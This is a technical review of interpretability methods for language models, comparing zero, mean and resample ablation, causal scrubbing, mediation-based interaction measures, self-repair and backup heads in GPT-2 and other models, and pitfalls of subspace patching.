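A simple case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a component's activation is a single number with mean μ and variance σ², and that raising it by one always raises the output by u. Replacing a with r then changes the output by u(a − r) in size. The average squared change is:

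| Replacement | Formula | Component A: μ = 1, σ² = 4, u = 1 | Component B: μ = 5, σ² = 1, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | u²(σ² + μ²) | 5 | 26 |
| Mean | u²σ² | 4 | 1 |
| Resample | 2u²σ² | 8 | 2 |

Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because the old value and the new one both vary. Half of the effect comes from losing the right value, and the other half from inserting a wrong one.

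Zero ablation ranks B far above A, while the other two methods rank A higher. B's output is large but nearly constant. Later layers may need that constant, but it carries little information about the prompt.

Guo and colleagues classify components by subtracting the value of S under zero ablation from its value under swapping. In the simple case, the result is proportional to σ² − μ². They describe a component with a positive result as carrying content and one with a negative result as providing support that the rest of the computation needs. They also prove an approximate version for networks, under assumptions about how the activation divides into those two parts.

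To check that the labels did not depend on using zero, they repeated the comparison with the mean. Their results imply these values of S:

| Part of GPT-2 small | Zero | Mean | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.170 |
| Tenth attention layer | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.038 |

Swapping had the largest effect in both rows, so both parts kept the "content" label. But this check was easy to pass, because in the simple case swapping in a value from an unrelated prompt always has twice the effect of mean ablation, so every component would get the same label. The size of the effect also varied widely. Swapping was more than twice as damaging as zeroing for the MLP layer and about four times as damaging for the attention layer.

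Guo and colleagues describe mean ablation as gentler than zero ablation, but here it did more damage in both rows. Under the simple formula this is impossible, since σ² can't be greater than σ² + μ². The real layers evidently respond to the replacements in a more complicated way.

They also report that the first MLP layer ranked first of 24 parts under swapping but ninth by a standard zero-ablation score. This difference probably comes more from how the standard score is calculated than from the use of zeros, because the layer also ranked first under zero ablation when they used S.

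Replacing a component's activation with noise did less damage than replacing it with a real activation from another prompt. For the first MLP layer, S was 0.101 with normally distributed noise, 0.181 with an activation from a similar factual prompt and 0.196 with one from a Mary-and-John sentence. The exact ratio depends on how much noise the experimenter uses, but the difference suggests that information in the real activations caused some of the damage.

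### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how a network works by resampling activations in every way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Suppose a researcher thinks that a component records only whether a number in the prompt is greater than 10. If the number is 15, they can replace the component's activation with its value on any other prompt whose number is greater than 10. Components that play no part in the explanation can take their values from any prompt.

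The usual score is

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (normal loss − shuffled loss) × 100%.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss after all the resampling. To get the shuffled loss, the researcher scores the model's outputs against the answers to other, randomly chosen prompts. If the normal loss is 2, the shuffled loss is 10 and the scrubbed loss is 4, the explanation recovers 75% of the loss.

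Causal scrubbing uses resampling rather than zero or mean ablation for three reasons, one of which is that zero and mean ablation both move the network away from its usual states in an arbitrary way. Even an average of usual states may not be a usual state.

The replacement can also push the score in either direction, even when the component is irrelevant. Suppose that replacing a component's output with its mean raises a model's numerical answers by 1. If the right answer is 10 and the model normally gives 12, the error grows from 2 to 3 and the component looks useful. If the model normally gives 8, the error shrinks from 2 to 1 and the component looks harmful.

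A remaining objection to replacing a component's output with a constant is that this removes variation the model may depend on. For example, dropout is a training method that sets random activations to zero so that the network learns to work without them. A network trained this way might normally use component B but switch to a backup when B is zero. Zero ablation would then make B look unimportant, whereas using B's value from another prompt would leave the backup off and performance would fall. Zero ablation misleads in this example because the network was trained with zeros, so choosing a value that occurred in training isn't enough.

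Resampling, which replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt, is a good way to test a claim that the component doesn't matter. If the claim is true, performance should stay about the same. Resampling is less suited to measuring how much a component contributes, because it adds the harm from wrong information to the harm from losing the right information.

### The limits of resampling

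Resampling replaces a component's value with one that occurs on real inputs, but it can produce combinations that never occur. This happened in the two tiny networks, where a and b always match on real inputs. The problem grows with the number of replaced components. If the researcher replaces both a and b with values from the same input, they will still match, but if the values come from two inputs chosen separately from the five, they will match only a fifth of the time.

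*Causal Scrubbing* describes both versions as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Drawing each value separately tests the stronger claim that the relationship between the components doesn't matter either. The method doesn't draw every irrelevant value separately, partly because its developers expected a network to need some of the usual correlations, though they weren't sure which.

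Guo and colleagues tried to keep their swaps realistic by choosing each replacement from the ten prompts most similar to the original, judged by the model's score for the answer and how much each layer contributed to it. Matching prompts this way seems to have made little difference. When they varied the number of candidates from one to 100, or chose prompts at random, S for the first MLP layer stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 without a clear trend. Either mismatched activations were not the main source of damage, or this measure of similarity did not capture the mismatches that mattered.

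Swapping can also break a model. When GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated sequence, it gave the right word, "refining", a probability of 81%. After a swap in the first MLP layer, the word ranked 3,408th. S was above 1 for this layer here, and Guo and colleagues exclude such cases because the swap has probably done more than change one piece of information. An S above 1 is a sensible warning sign, but a value below 1 doesn't show that the edited state was natural.

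Comparing average losses creates a separate problem, because improvements on some prompts can cancel out damage on others. Suppose a model's losses on four prompts are 1, 3, 1 and 3, and resampling changes them to 3, 1, 3 and 1. The average is 2 both times, so under causal scrubbing the explanation would recover 100% of the loss, even though the loss changed on every prompt. Such cancellation is more likely when the original model makes many mistakes, since resampling can't improve on a perfect score.

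Comparing the losses prompt by prompt would reveal the change, which averages 2 in size. A researcher could also compare the two sets of outputs directly, or look for the permitted swap that does the most harm. The argument for using averages is that some differences are just random interference between parts of the network, which an explanation of average performance needn't cover. But a computation that makes no difference on average in one set of prompts may be important in another, so researchers should be reluctant to ignore it if they want to know how the model will behave on new prompts.

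A perfect causal scrubbing score also doesn't show that the explanation is detailed enough. If a researcher describes a network only as "sorting the list", the test can't show which sorting method it uses. To test for a particular method, they would have to say what each intermediate component computes and resample accordingly.

### Removing a few components

Several studies have found that the choice between zero and the mean makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that particular skills depend on. They ablated random groups of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate how much each head mattered.

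Five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B seemed most important for mathematics. Replacing their outputs with zeros lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 40.6 percentage points, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic, accuracy fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points respectively, and on four general benchmarks it fell by an average of 1.0 point with either replacement. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points.

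The difference between replacing the heads with zeros and replacing them with the mean was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It may also be slightly exaggerated, because Bair and colleagues had used zeros when choosing which heads to study.

They also found a few heads in the first two layers that many tasks depended on. Without one of them, the model repeated sentences in its reasoning and gave the same function as the answer to every problem in one coding test. Repeating the comparison on these heads would be more informative. If later layers rely on a constant output from such a head, zero ablation should do much more harm than mean ablation.

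Li and Subramani compared zeros and means more broadly, using five language models and six tasks that included addition, science questions and the Mary-and-John task. They found a circuit for each task, ablated it both ways, and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP layers, the losses with zeros and with means had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuits.

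The main conclusion also held with either value. With one of the two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did, by 0.7 points with zeros and 1.6 points with means. These circuits were therefore not specific to their tasks. The neuron circuits were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 points with means.

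A high correlation doesn't mean that the effects were the same size. With the other search method, replacing the activations of neuron circuits in two Llama models with zeros lowered accuracy by 48% and 49% of its normal level, while replacing them with means lowered it by 39% and 36%. These figures exclude the loss from ablating random neurons. A researcher could therefore trust the broad pattern more than any single figure.

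### Keeping only a circuit

The replacement value matters much more when a researcher keeps a circuit and replaces everything else. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested both kinds of experiment on a 12-layer language model with the GPT-2 small architecture. The components were 46,080 individual neurons and attention-head channels. Oskin calculated how much each contributed to the logit of the predicted token and treated the largest contributors as the circuit.

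| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the circuit changes the prediction | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keeping only the circuit preserves the prediction | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The removal results differed by at most seven points. In the other test, the same circuit looked about eleven times as successful with zeros as with resampled values.

Oskin attributes the high score for zeros to contributions that lower the predicted token's logit. In this model, these typically totaled 20 times the net of all upward and downward contributions. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those downward contributions, so the predicted token can end up with a higher logit than in the intact model.

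This explanation seems incomplete, because zeroing also removes a lot of support for the token. Suppose the components contribute 210 in favour of the token and 200 against it, for a net of 10, and the circuit supplies 9 of the 210. The other components then contribute 201 in favour and 200 against, for a net of 1. Replacing them all with zeros lowers the total only from 10 to 9, at least before the circuit's own activations change in response.

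Resampling leaves contributions of around 200 both for and against the token, but they now come from a prompt that may have a different answer. If the support falls by 5%, the token loses about 10, which is more than the 9 the circuit adds. Mean ablation has a similar problem, because the average contributions for and against this token needn't balance. Zero ablation makes the circuit look better than it is by removing the contributions that compete with it, including any support for rival tokens.

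The number of replaced components also helps explain why the two tests differ. If component i affects the logit by uᵢ per unit, switching its replacement from rᵢ to sᵢ changes the logit by uᵢ(sᵢ − rᵢ). The total change is the sum over all replaced components. In Oskin's model, about 53 components typically supply 90% of the net contribution. Removing them means replacing 53 components, while keeping only them means replacing 46,027, or 868 times as many. Even if the individual changes were unrelated and about equal in size, their total would typically be about 29 times as large (roughly the square root of 868). If they also all had the same sign, it would be 868 times as large.

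When a researcher removes an important circuit, its large contribution disappears whichever replacement value they use, and most of the network keeps its usual activations. The findings of Bair and colleagues and of Li and Subramani fit this, since both groups removed a small share of the model. Neither group compared its replacement values with resampling. Oskin did and still got similar results, though only in one small model and with a yes-or-no outcome. Guo and colleagues found that a finer measure can vary by a factor of two or more even when they replace a single layer's output.

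Most faithfulness scores come from keeping only a circuit and replacing everything else, which may help explain why Miller and colleagues found them so sensitive to procedure. A high score with zeros is weak evidence unless it stays high with other replacements. Guo and colleagues kept only the first MLP layer and the tenth attention layer of GPT-2 small, replaced the other 22 layers with zeros, and retained 70% accuracy on factual prompts. This is useful for making a smaller model, but the two layers might do much worse if the other 22 had resampled values instead. A low score with zeros is stronger evidence, such as the poor results Bair and colleagues report from early experiments that kept mainly their task-specific heads and replaced the rest with zeros.

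It also helps to check what the model predicts with every component removed. Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that would produce the same token as the full model when all other components at that position were set to zero. In 12% of the 150 predictions tested, the model gave the same token with no components, using only the vector for the current token. Oskin excluded those cases, and the search succeeded for 115 of the others, with a median of eight components. Eight randomly chosen components never produced that token.

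To test whether this depended on setting the removed components to zero, Oskin replaced them with a linear function of the state each layer receives. This fixed function accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream, and its output varies with the prompt. A related search then needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the rest were zero. This is good evidence that small sets can be enough even when the other components are not set to zero. But because the linear function carries information about the prompt, it is a much more helpful background than activations from an unrelated prompt. By itself, it gave the right token for a quarter of predictions, which Oskin also excluded.

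## Interaction and compensation between components

Even with a fixed replacement value, a component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Ablating a head may change nothing if another head can do the same job. Restoring a head may also have no effect if it only works together with others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence using mediation analysis, which divides a cause's total effect among the routes by which it reaches the outcome.

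### Corrupting and restoring measure different things

A training course might raise wages partly by teaching skills and partly by giving people a certificate. The certificate is a mediator because some of the course's effect on wages passes through it. To measure that part, an economist would need to know what people would earn if they took the course but got no certificate. Few such people exist, but a patching experiment directly creates the equivalent case in a model.

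In patching, the prompt is the cause and the patched component is the mediator. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M(a) and M(a′) the component's activations on each. Y(a) is the logit difference when the model runs normally on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the logit difference when it runs on a with the component's activation from a′. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define three quantities:

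- The natural indirect effect is the loss from corrupting the component in a clean run: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
- The pure indirect effect is the gain from restoring the component in a corrupted run: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
- The interaction is the difference between them: INT = NIE − PIE.

These names follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001 and used that name for what VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect, so two papers can use the same term for different quantities.

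Corrupting a component and restoring it both switch the component between the same two values. The two experiments differ in the background, meaning the information that travels around the component through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. The background is clean when the researcher corrupts the component and corrupted when the researcher restores it. INT is the amount by which the component's effect changes between these two backgrounds. The name "pure indirect effect" is therefore slightly misleading, since that effect also depends on a background, the corrupted one.

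### An illustration with a backup head

Suppose two heads can each supply the right name, so that the logit difference is 4 if either head has its clean value and 0 if neither does.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 4 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 4 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

Corrupting head 1 in the clean run has an effect of 4 − 4 = 0. Restoring it in the corrupted run has an effect of 4 − 0 = 4. The interaction is 0 − 4 = −4. The first experiment alone would suggest that head 1 is irrelevant, and the second that it accounts for the whole behaviour. Both measurements are correct, because the model can do the task without head 1 and head 1 is also enough to do it. A Shapley value would assign 2 to each head.

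If the model instead needed both heads, the logit difference would be 4 only in the first row. Corrupting head 1 would then have an effect of 4, restoring it alone would have an effect of 0, and the interaction would be +4.

### When interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on two distances and a curvature. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the resulting residual stream into the logit difference. Then

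INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four states in the experiment. Second derivatives measure how quickly a function's slope changes. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram).

For example, suppose the component's output changes from 1 to 3 and the bypass from 2 to 5. If later layers multiply the two numbers, the four combinations give 2, 5, 6 and 15. Changing the component then raises the output by 4 against the corrupted background (from 2 to 6) and by 10 against the clean one (from 5 to 15), so the interaction is 6, which is 2 × 3 × 1. If later layers add the numbers instead, changing the component raises the output by 2 against either background, so the interaction is zero. The interaction is also zero whenever Ψ is affine, meaning linear apart from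 a constant, and it shrinks when the two prompts are similar, because δ_M and δ_B are then small.

Two corners of the parallelogram are natural states, one for each prompt. The other two combine a component's value from one prompt with a bypass from the other, so INT always depends on how the network responds to mixtures. Network 1 outputs a + ReLU(a − b). If the clean input is 3 and the corrupted input is 1, corrupting b in the clean run raises the output from 3 to 5, while restoring b in the corrupted run leaves the output at 1. The interaction is −2, even though the ReLU term that produces it is zero on every real input. A nonzero interaction therefore doesn't show that two parts of a network affect each other in normal operation.

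Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings to see how much interaction matters in practice. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary-and-John | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
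| Mary-and-John | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary-and-John | Unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

Very similar prompts are not always the best choice, because they reduce the interaction partly by narrowing what the experiment tests. When the two names swap places, one name still occurs twice, so the output of heads that detect repetition changes little. Ranking heads by NIE would then leave all four of the known circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, outside the top 26. With unrelated names, one of these four ranks second.

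Interaction was also almost absent from models that researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance which circuit a method should find. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each later step reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add up. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interaction.

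### What each ranking misses

The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small shows which heads each experiment overlooks. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Role | Effect of restoring (PIE) | Effect of corrupting (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
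| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Writes against the right name | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

The first two heads are name movers. They rank first and second of all 144 heads by the effect of restoring them, but 12th and 142nd by the effect of corrupting them. The next two heads show the reverse pattern, because they pass on information about the repeated name, which is useful only if the heads that act on it are also working from the clean prompt. The circuit has nine such early heads. All nine rank in the top 26 by corrupting, but only one does by restoring.

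The effects of ablating single heads also don't predict the effect of ablating several at once. The cross-interaction of two components is the damage from ablating both, minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. In the backup illustration it is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. The cross-interaction is thus positive for redundant heads, whereas their INT is negative. Larger groups also have a term for every subset of three or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million terms, including those for pairs, so nobody can list them all for a large model.

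Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads with their values on the corrupted prompt. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and by less than replacing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads helped when the circuit was intact, since replacing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit had been replaced, they pushed the model towards the wrong name, and replacing them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

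A faithfulness test of this circuit would produce only the 1.44, which properly measures how well the circuit works without the other heads. It doesn't show what those heads contribute in general, because their contribution changes sign with the background.

Circuits that researchers have described as simple chains can also contain hidden redundancy. One such circuit in GPT-2 small is used to determine whether one year is later than another, and its early MLP layers supposedly build on one another in sequence. Ablating only the second layer lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating only the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The two layers evidently overlap in function, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

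### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers noticed compensation well before they described it as interaction. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small that don't normally copy the right name start doing so when the name movers are knocked out. They called these backup name movers and listed eight of them. They also found negative name movers, which push the output away from the right name, and speculated that these help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

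*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how well the compensation works. Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, so a researcher who ablated only those heads might conclude that they supply about a tenth of it. But the ablation also raised the eight backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

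However, the heads labelled "backup" behave quite differently from one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight, which resemble name movers, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Their figures imply that the eight heads' effects grew by about 1.06 in total after the name movers were ablated, and that a single head accounted for 0.60 of this. That head normally reduces performance on the task by 0.36 but improves it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated, so more than half of its change comes from no longer hurting performance.

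*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a similar mechanism in the two negative name movers, which account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. These heads suppress names that the model is already predicting, so when the name movers stop promoting the right name, the negative heads suppress it less.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from training with dropout. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They replaced the output of each layer, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts and calculated the direct effect of every later layer, which is how much that layer's output raises the answer's logit without passing through any other layer.

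In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the edit. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

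Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single heads and on ordinary text, including a million tokens of one model's training data. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

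Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, an operation that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that is left. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then with later layers held fixed

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

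Suppose that the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, rather than −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough figure.

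### Is compensation normal function or a product of the edit?

It would be odd for training to produce backup components for a failure that never happens in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break components by accident, a kind of "natural dropout" that would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After finding the LayerNorm effect, they warned that many cases may be side effects of putting a model in states it was never trained to handle.

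Compensation after an ablation can reflect both the model's normal computation and the edit itself. LayerNorm, for example, rescales the residual stream on every input, but the particular rescaling that follows an ablation is a result of the edit.

Evidence from unedited runs suggests that much of the remaining compensation also comes from what layers ordinarily do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output led the next layer, in many cases, to supply part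 of it. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so this can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the strongest claim for normal function. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed these core neurons by degrees. A dose λ of +1 leaves a core neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If r is a later part of the network, its contribution to the verdict approximately followed

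E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to it. Suppose that own_r = 0 and γ_r = −2. This part lowers the score for the right verdict by 2 in a normal run, has no effect when λ = 0, and adds 2 when the core points the wrong way. Someone who had only ablated the core would see the contribution rise from −2 to 0 and might call it a repair. Yet r responded to the core in the same way throughout.

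Ahmad and colleagues found that lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the models. If r were a dormant backup, its contribution should instead have stayed flat until the core's signal was mostly gone and then risen. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those opposed it. They found the same kind of opposition in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit.

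This is good evidence that some compensation is the release of opposition that was already there, but it doesn't establish that all compensation works this way. The main experiments cover one task and one token position, and the researchers chose parts of the network that write words related to truth or falsity. A slightly curved response could also look straight over such a short range.

After an ablation, other heads can also start supporting the answer, rather than only stop opposing it. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ablating ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from components other than the known suppressing heads. Some of these components may also have been opposing the answer before the ablation, so the 0.51 may include reduced opposition as well as new support. Coarsely rounding the heads' weights, which left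 the heads active but less accurate, also triggered repair, so compensation is less likely to be specific to replacing an output with zeros.

Rushing and Nanda suggest another reason a backup head might have ordinary work to do. The backup name movers sometimes copy names on other text, so they may respond to a signal that a name still needs copying, and stay inactive when an earlier head has already copied it. This fits their broader hypothesis that each layer refines the model's current prediction. They also note, as evidence against it, that other components don't seem to compensate when heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, are ablated.

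The components that compensate for an ablation mostly seem to have roles in the unedited model too, while how much they compensate depends on the particular edit. A small ablation effect therefore correctly measures how the edited model behaves, but it can seriously underestimate what the ablated component contributed before the edit.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers have long discussed effects that have more causes than they need. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies two of their examples to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. In both cases, the bottle still breaks if one throw is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time may find no cause.

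Backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller writes that ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup until the first was gone. This seems too optimistic, since a perfect backup would fully compensate for the ablation and hide the first cause as well. Researchers can find name movers by ablation only to the extent that the backup heads compensate incompletely.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup head can have the same activations, derivatives and ablation effect as an irrelevant head. They distinguish the two by measuring how much a head's ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. The method's AUC, which measures how often it ranks a real backup above another head (0.5 by chance), was 0.94 for the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUC fell to 0.40 when they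 instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The method therefore requires knowing which heads to remove before taking the measurement.

Overdetermination is harder to search for, because both causes are active and neither stands out as the main one. It can arise whenever a later computation saturates. Suppose that two neurons each add 3 to the input of a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.998 with both neurons, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the output by only 0.045, but ablating both lowers it by 0.498. The function's curvature produces this gap, as we would expect from the bound on INT.

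Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. But researchers tend to keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, and partial redundancy can reduce the effects of important components below it. Mueller recommends activating components when they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them when they are active. In the backup illustration, activating head 1 by restoring it in the corrupted run reveals an effect of 4.

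### Interference between units

Economists would recognise compensation as a form of interference, in which treating one unit changes the outcome of another. Most simple methods for estimating effects assume this doesn't happen. Suppose 100 people are competing for 50 jobs, and a programme coaches half of them. Without coaching, 25 people in each half would find work. With it, 35 of the coached people do and only 15 of the others. Comparing the two groups suggests that coaching raises employment by 40 percentage points, even though 50 people have jobs either way.

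In a network, we can treat each head as a unit and its direct contribution to the logit as its outcome. Ablating a name mover changes the contributions of later heads, so the assumption fails. Spillovers in the job example make a useless programme look effective, whereas self-repair usually makes an important head look dispensable. The number of treated units matters in both settings. Results from a pilot that coaches ten people may be a poor guide to the effect of a national programme, just as the effect of ablating one head may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating 26.

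The assumption does hold between prompts, because a model's run on one prompt doesn't affect its run on another. A researcher can therefore average an ablation's effect over thousands of prompts without worrying about interference between them. Within a run, spillovers travel only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas job seekers can all affect one another.

Economists often limit interference by assigning whole towns to a programme, so that most spillovers stay within a town. They can compare towns where different shares of people receive coaching, but they can't make the uncoached people act as if the programme didn't exist. A network researcher can do the equivalent by ablating some heads and freezing the others at their original values. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response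 had been partly compensating for the ablation. But the frozen run combines missing name movers with backup values computed when the name movers were present, and no prompt produces that combination either.

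## Interventions that work through pathways the model does not normally use

While compensation can hide a component's importance, an edit can make an unimportant component look important by producing the answer a researcher predicted through a hidden pathway, which is computation that is inactive on natural states but affects the output under an intervention. The ReLU term in network 1 is a simple example. The risk is greatest when a researcher uses an optimiser to find the edit, because the optimiser selects for the right answer regardless of the pathway that produces it.

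### Patching one direction at a time

An attention head or layer often carries several kinds of information at once, so patching all of it can't isolate any one of them. Many researchers believe networks store a feature, such as whether a name comes first or second in a sentence, as a direction in activation space. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Subspace patching changes an activation only along one or more chosen directions.

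Let v be a vector of length 1, h_B the activation on the prompt being run, and h_A the activation on the other prompt. If p_A and p_B measure how far the two activations extend along v, then

patched activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Suppose h_A = (5, 2) and h_B = (1, 4). If v points along the first coordinate, the patched activation is (5, 4). If v is the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8), both coordinates change, and the result is (1.48, 4.64).

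The hard part is finding the right direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns it from examples:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that could solve the task. For the Mary-and-John task, one of its variables might record whether the repeated name comes first.
2. The researcher chooses a place in the network, and how many directions to use for that variable.
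3. For each pair of prompts, a target and a source, a matrix W converts both activations into new coordinates. DAS overwrites the target's coordinates for the variable with the source's, then converts the result back.
4. The network finishes its run on the target prompt from this edited activation. The algorithm supplies the answer that should follow if only that variable had changed.
5. Gradient descent adjusts W to make that answer more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
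6. The researcher tests W on new pairs. The share of answers that match the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In symbols, the edited activation is

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_target + D W h_source],

where D selects the variable's coordinates and I is the identity matrix. Training rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the procedure requires W to find a direction that the model itself uses.

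### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with one input x and three hidden units. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, since it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5, we get:

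| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch has the same effect as patching the third unit, though it doesn't change that unit. It takes the difference of 4 in the disconnected unit and adds half of it to each of the first two units. The dormant unit becomes 2, and because its weight is 2, this adds the missing 4 to the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that patching along a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction changes the dormant one most when the mixture contains equal amounts of both.

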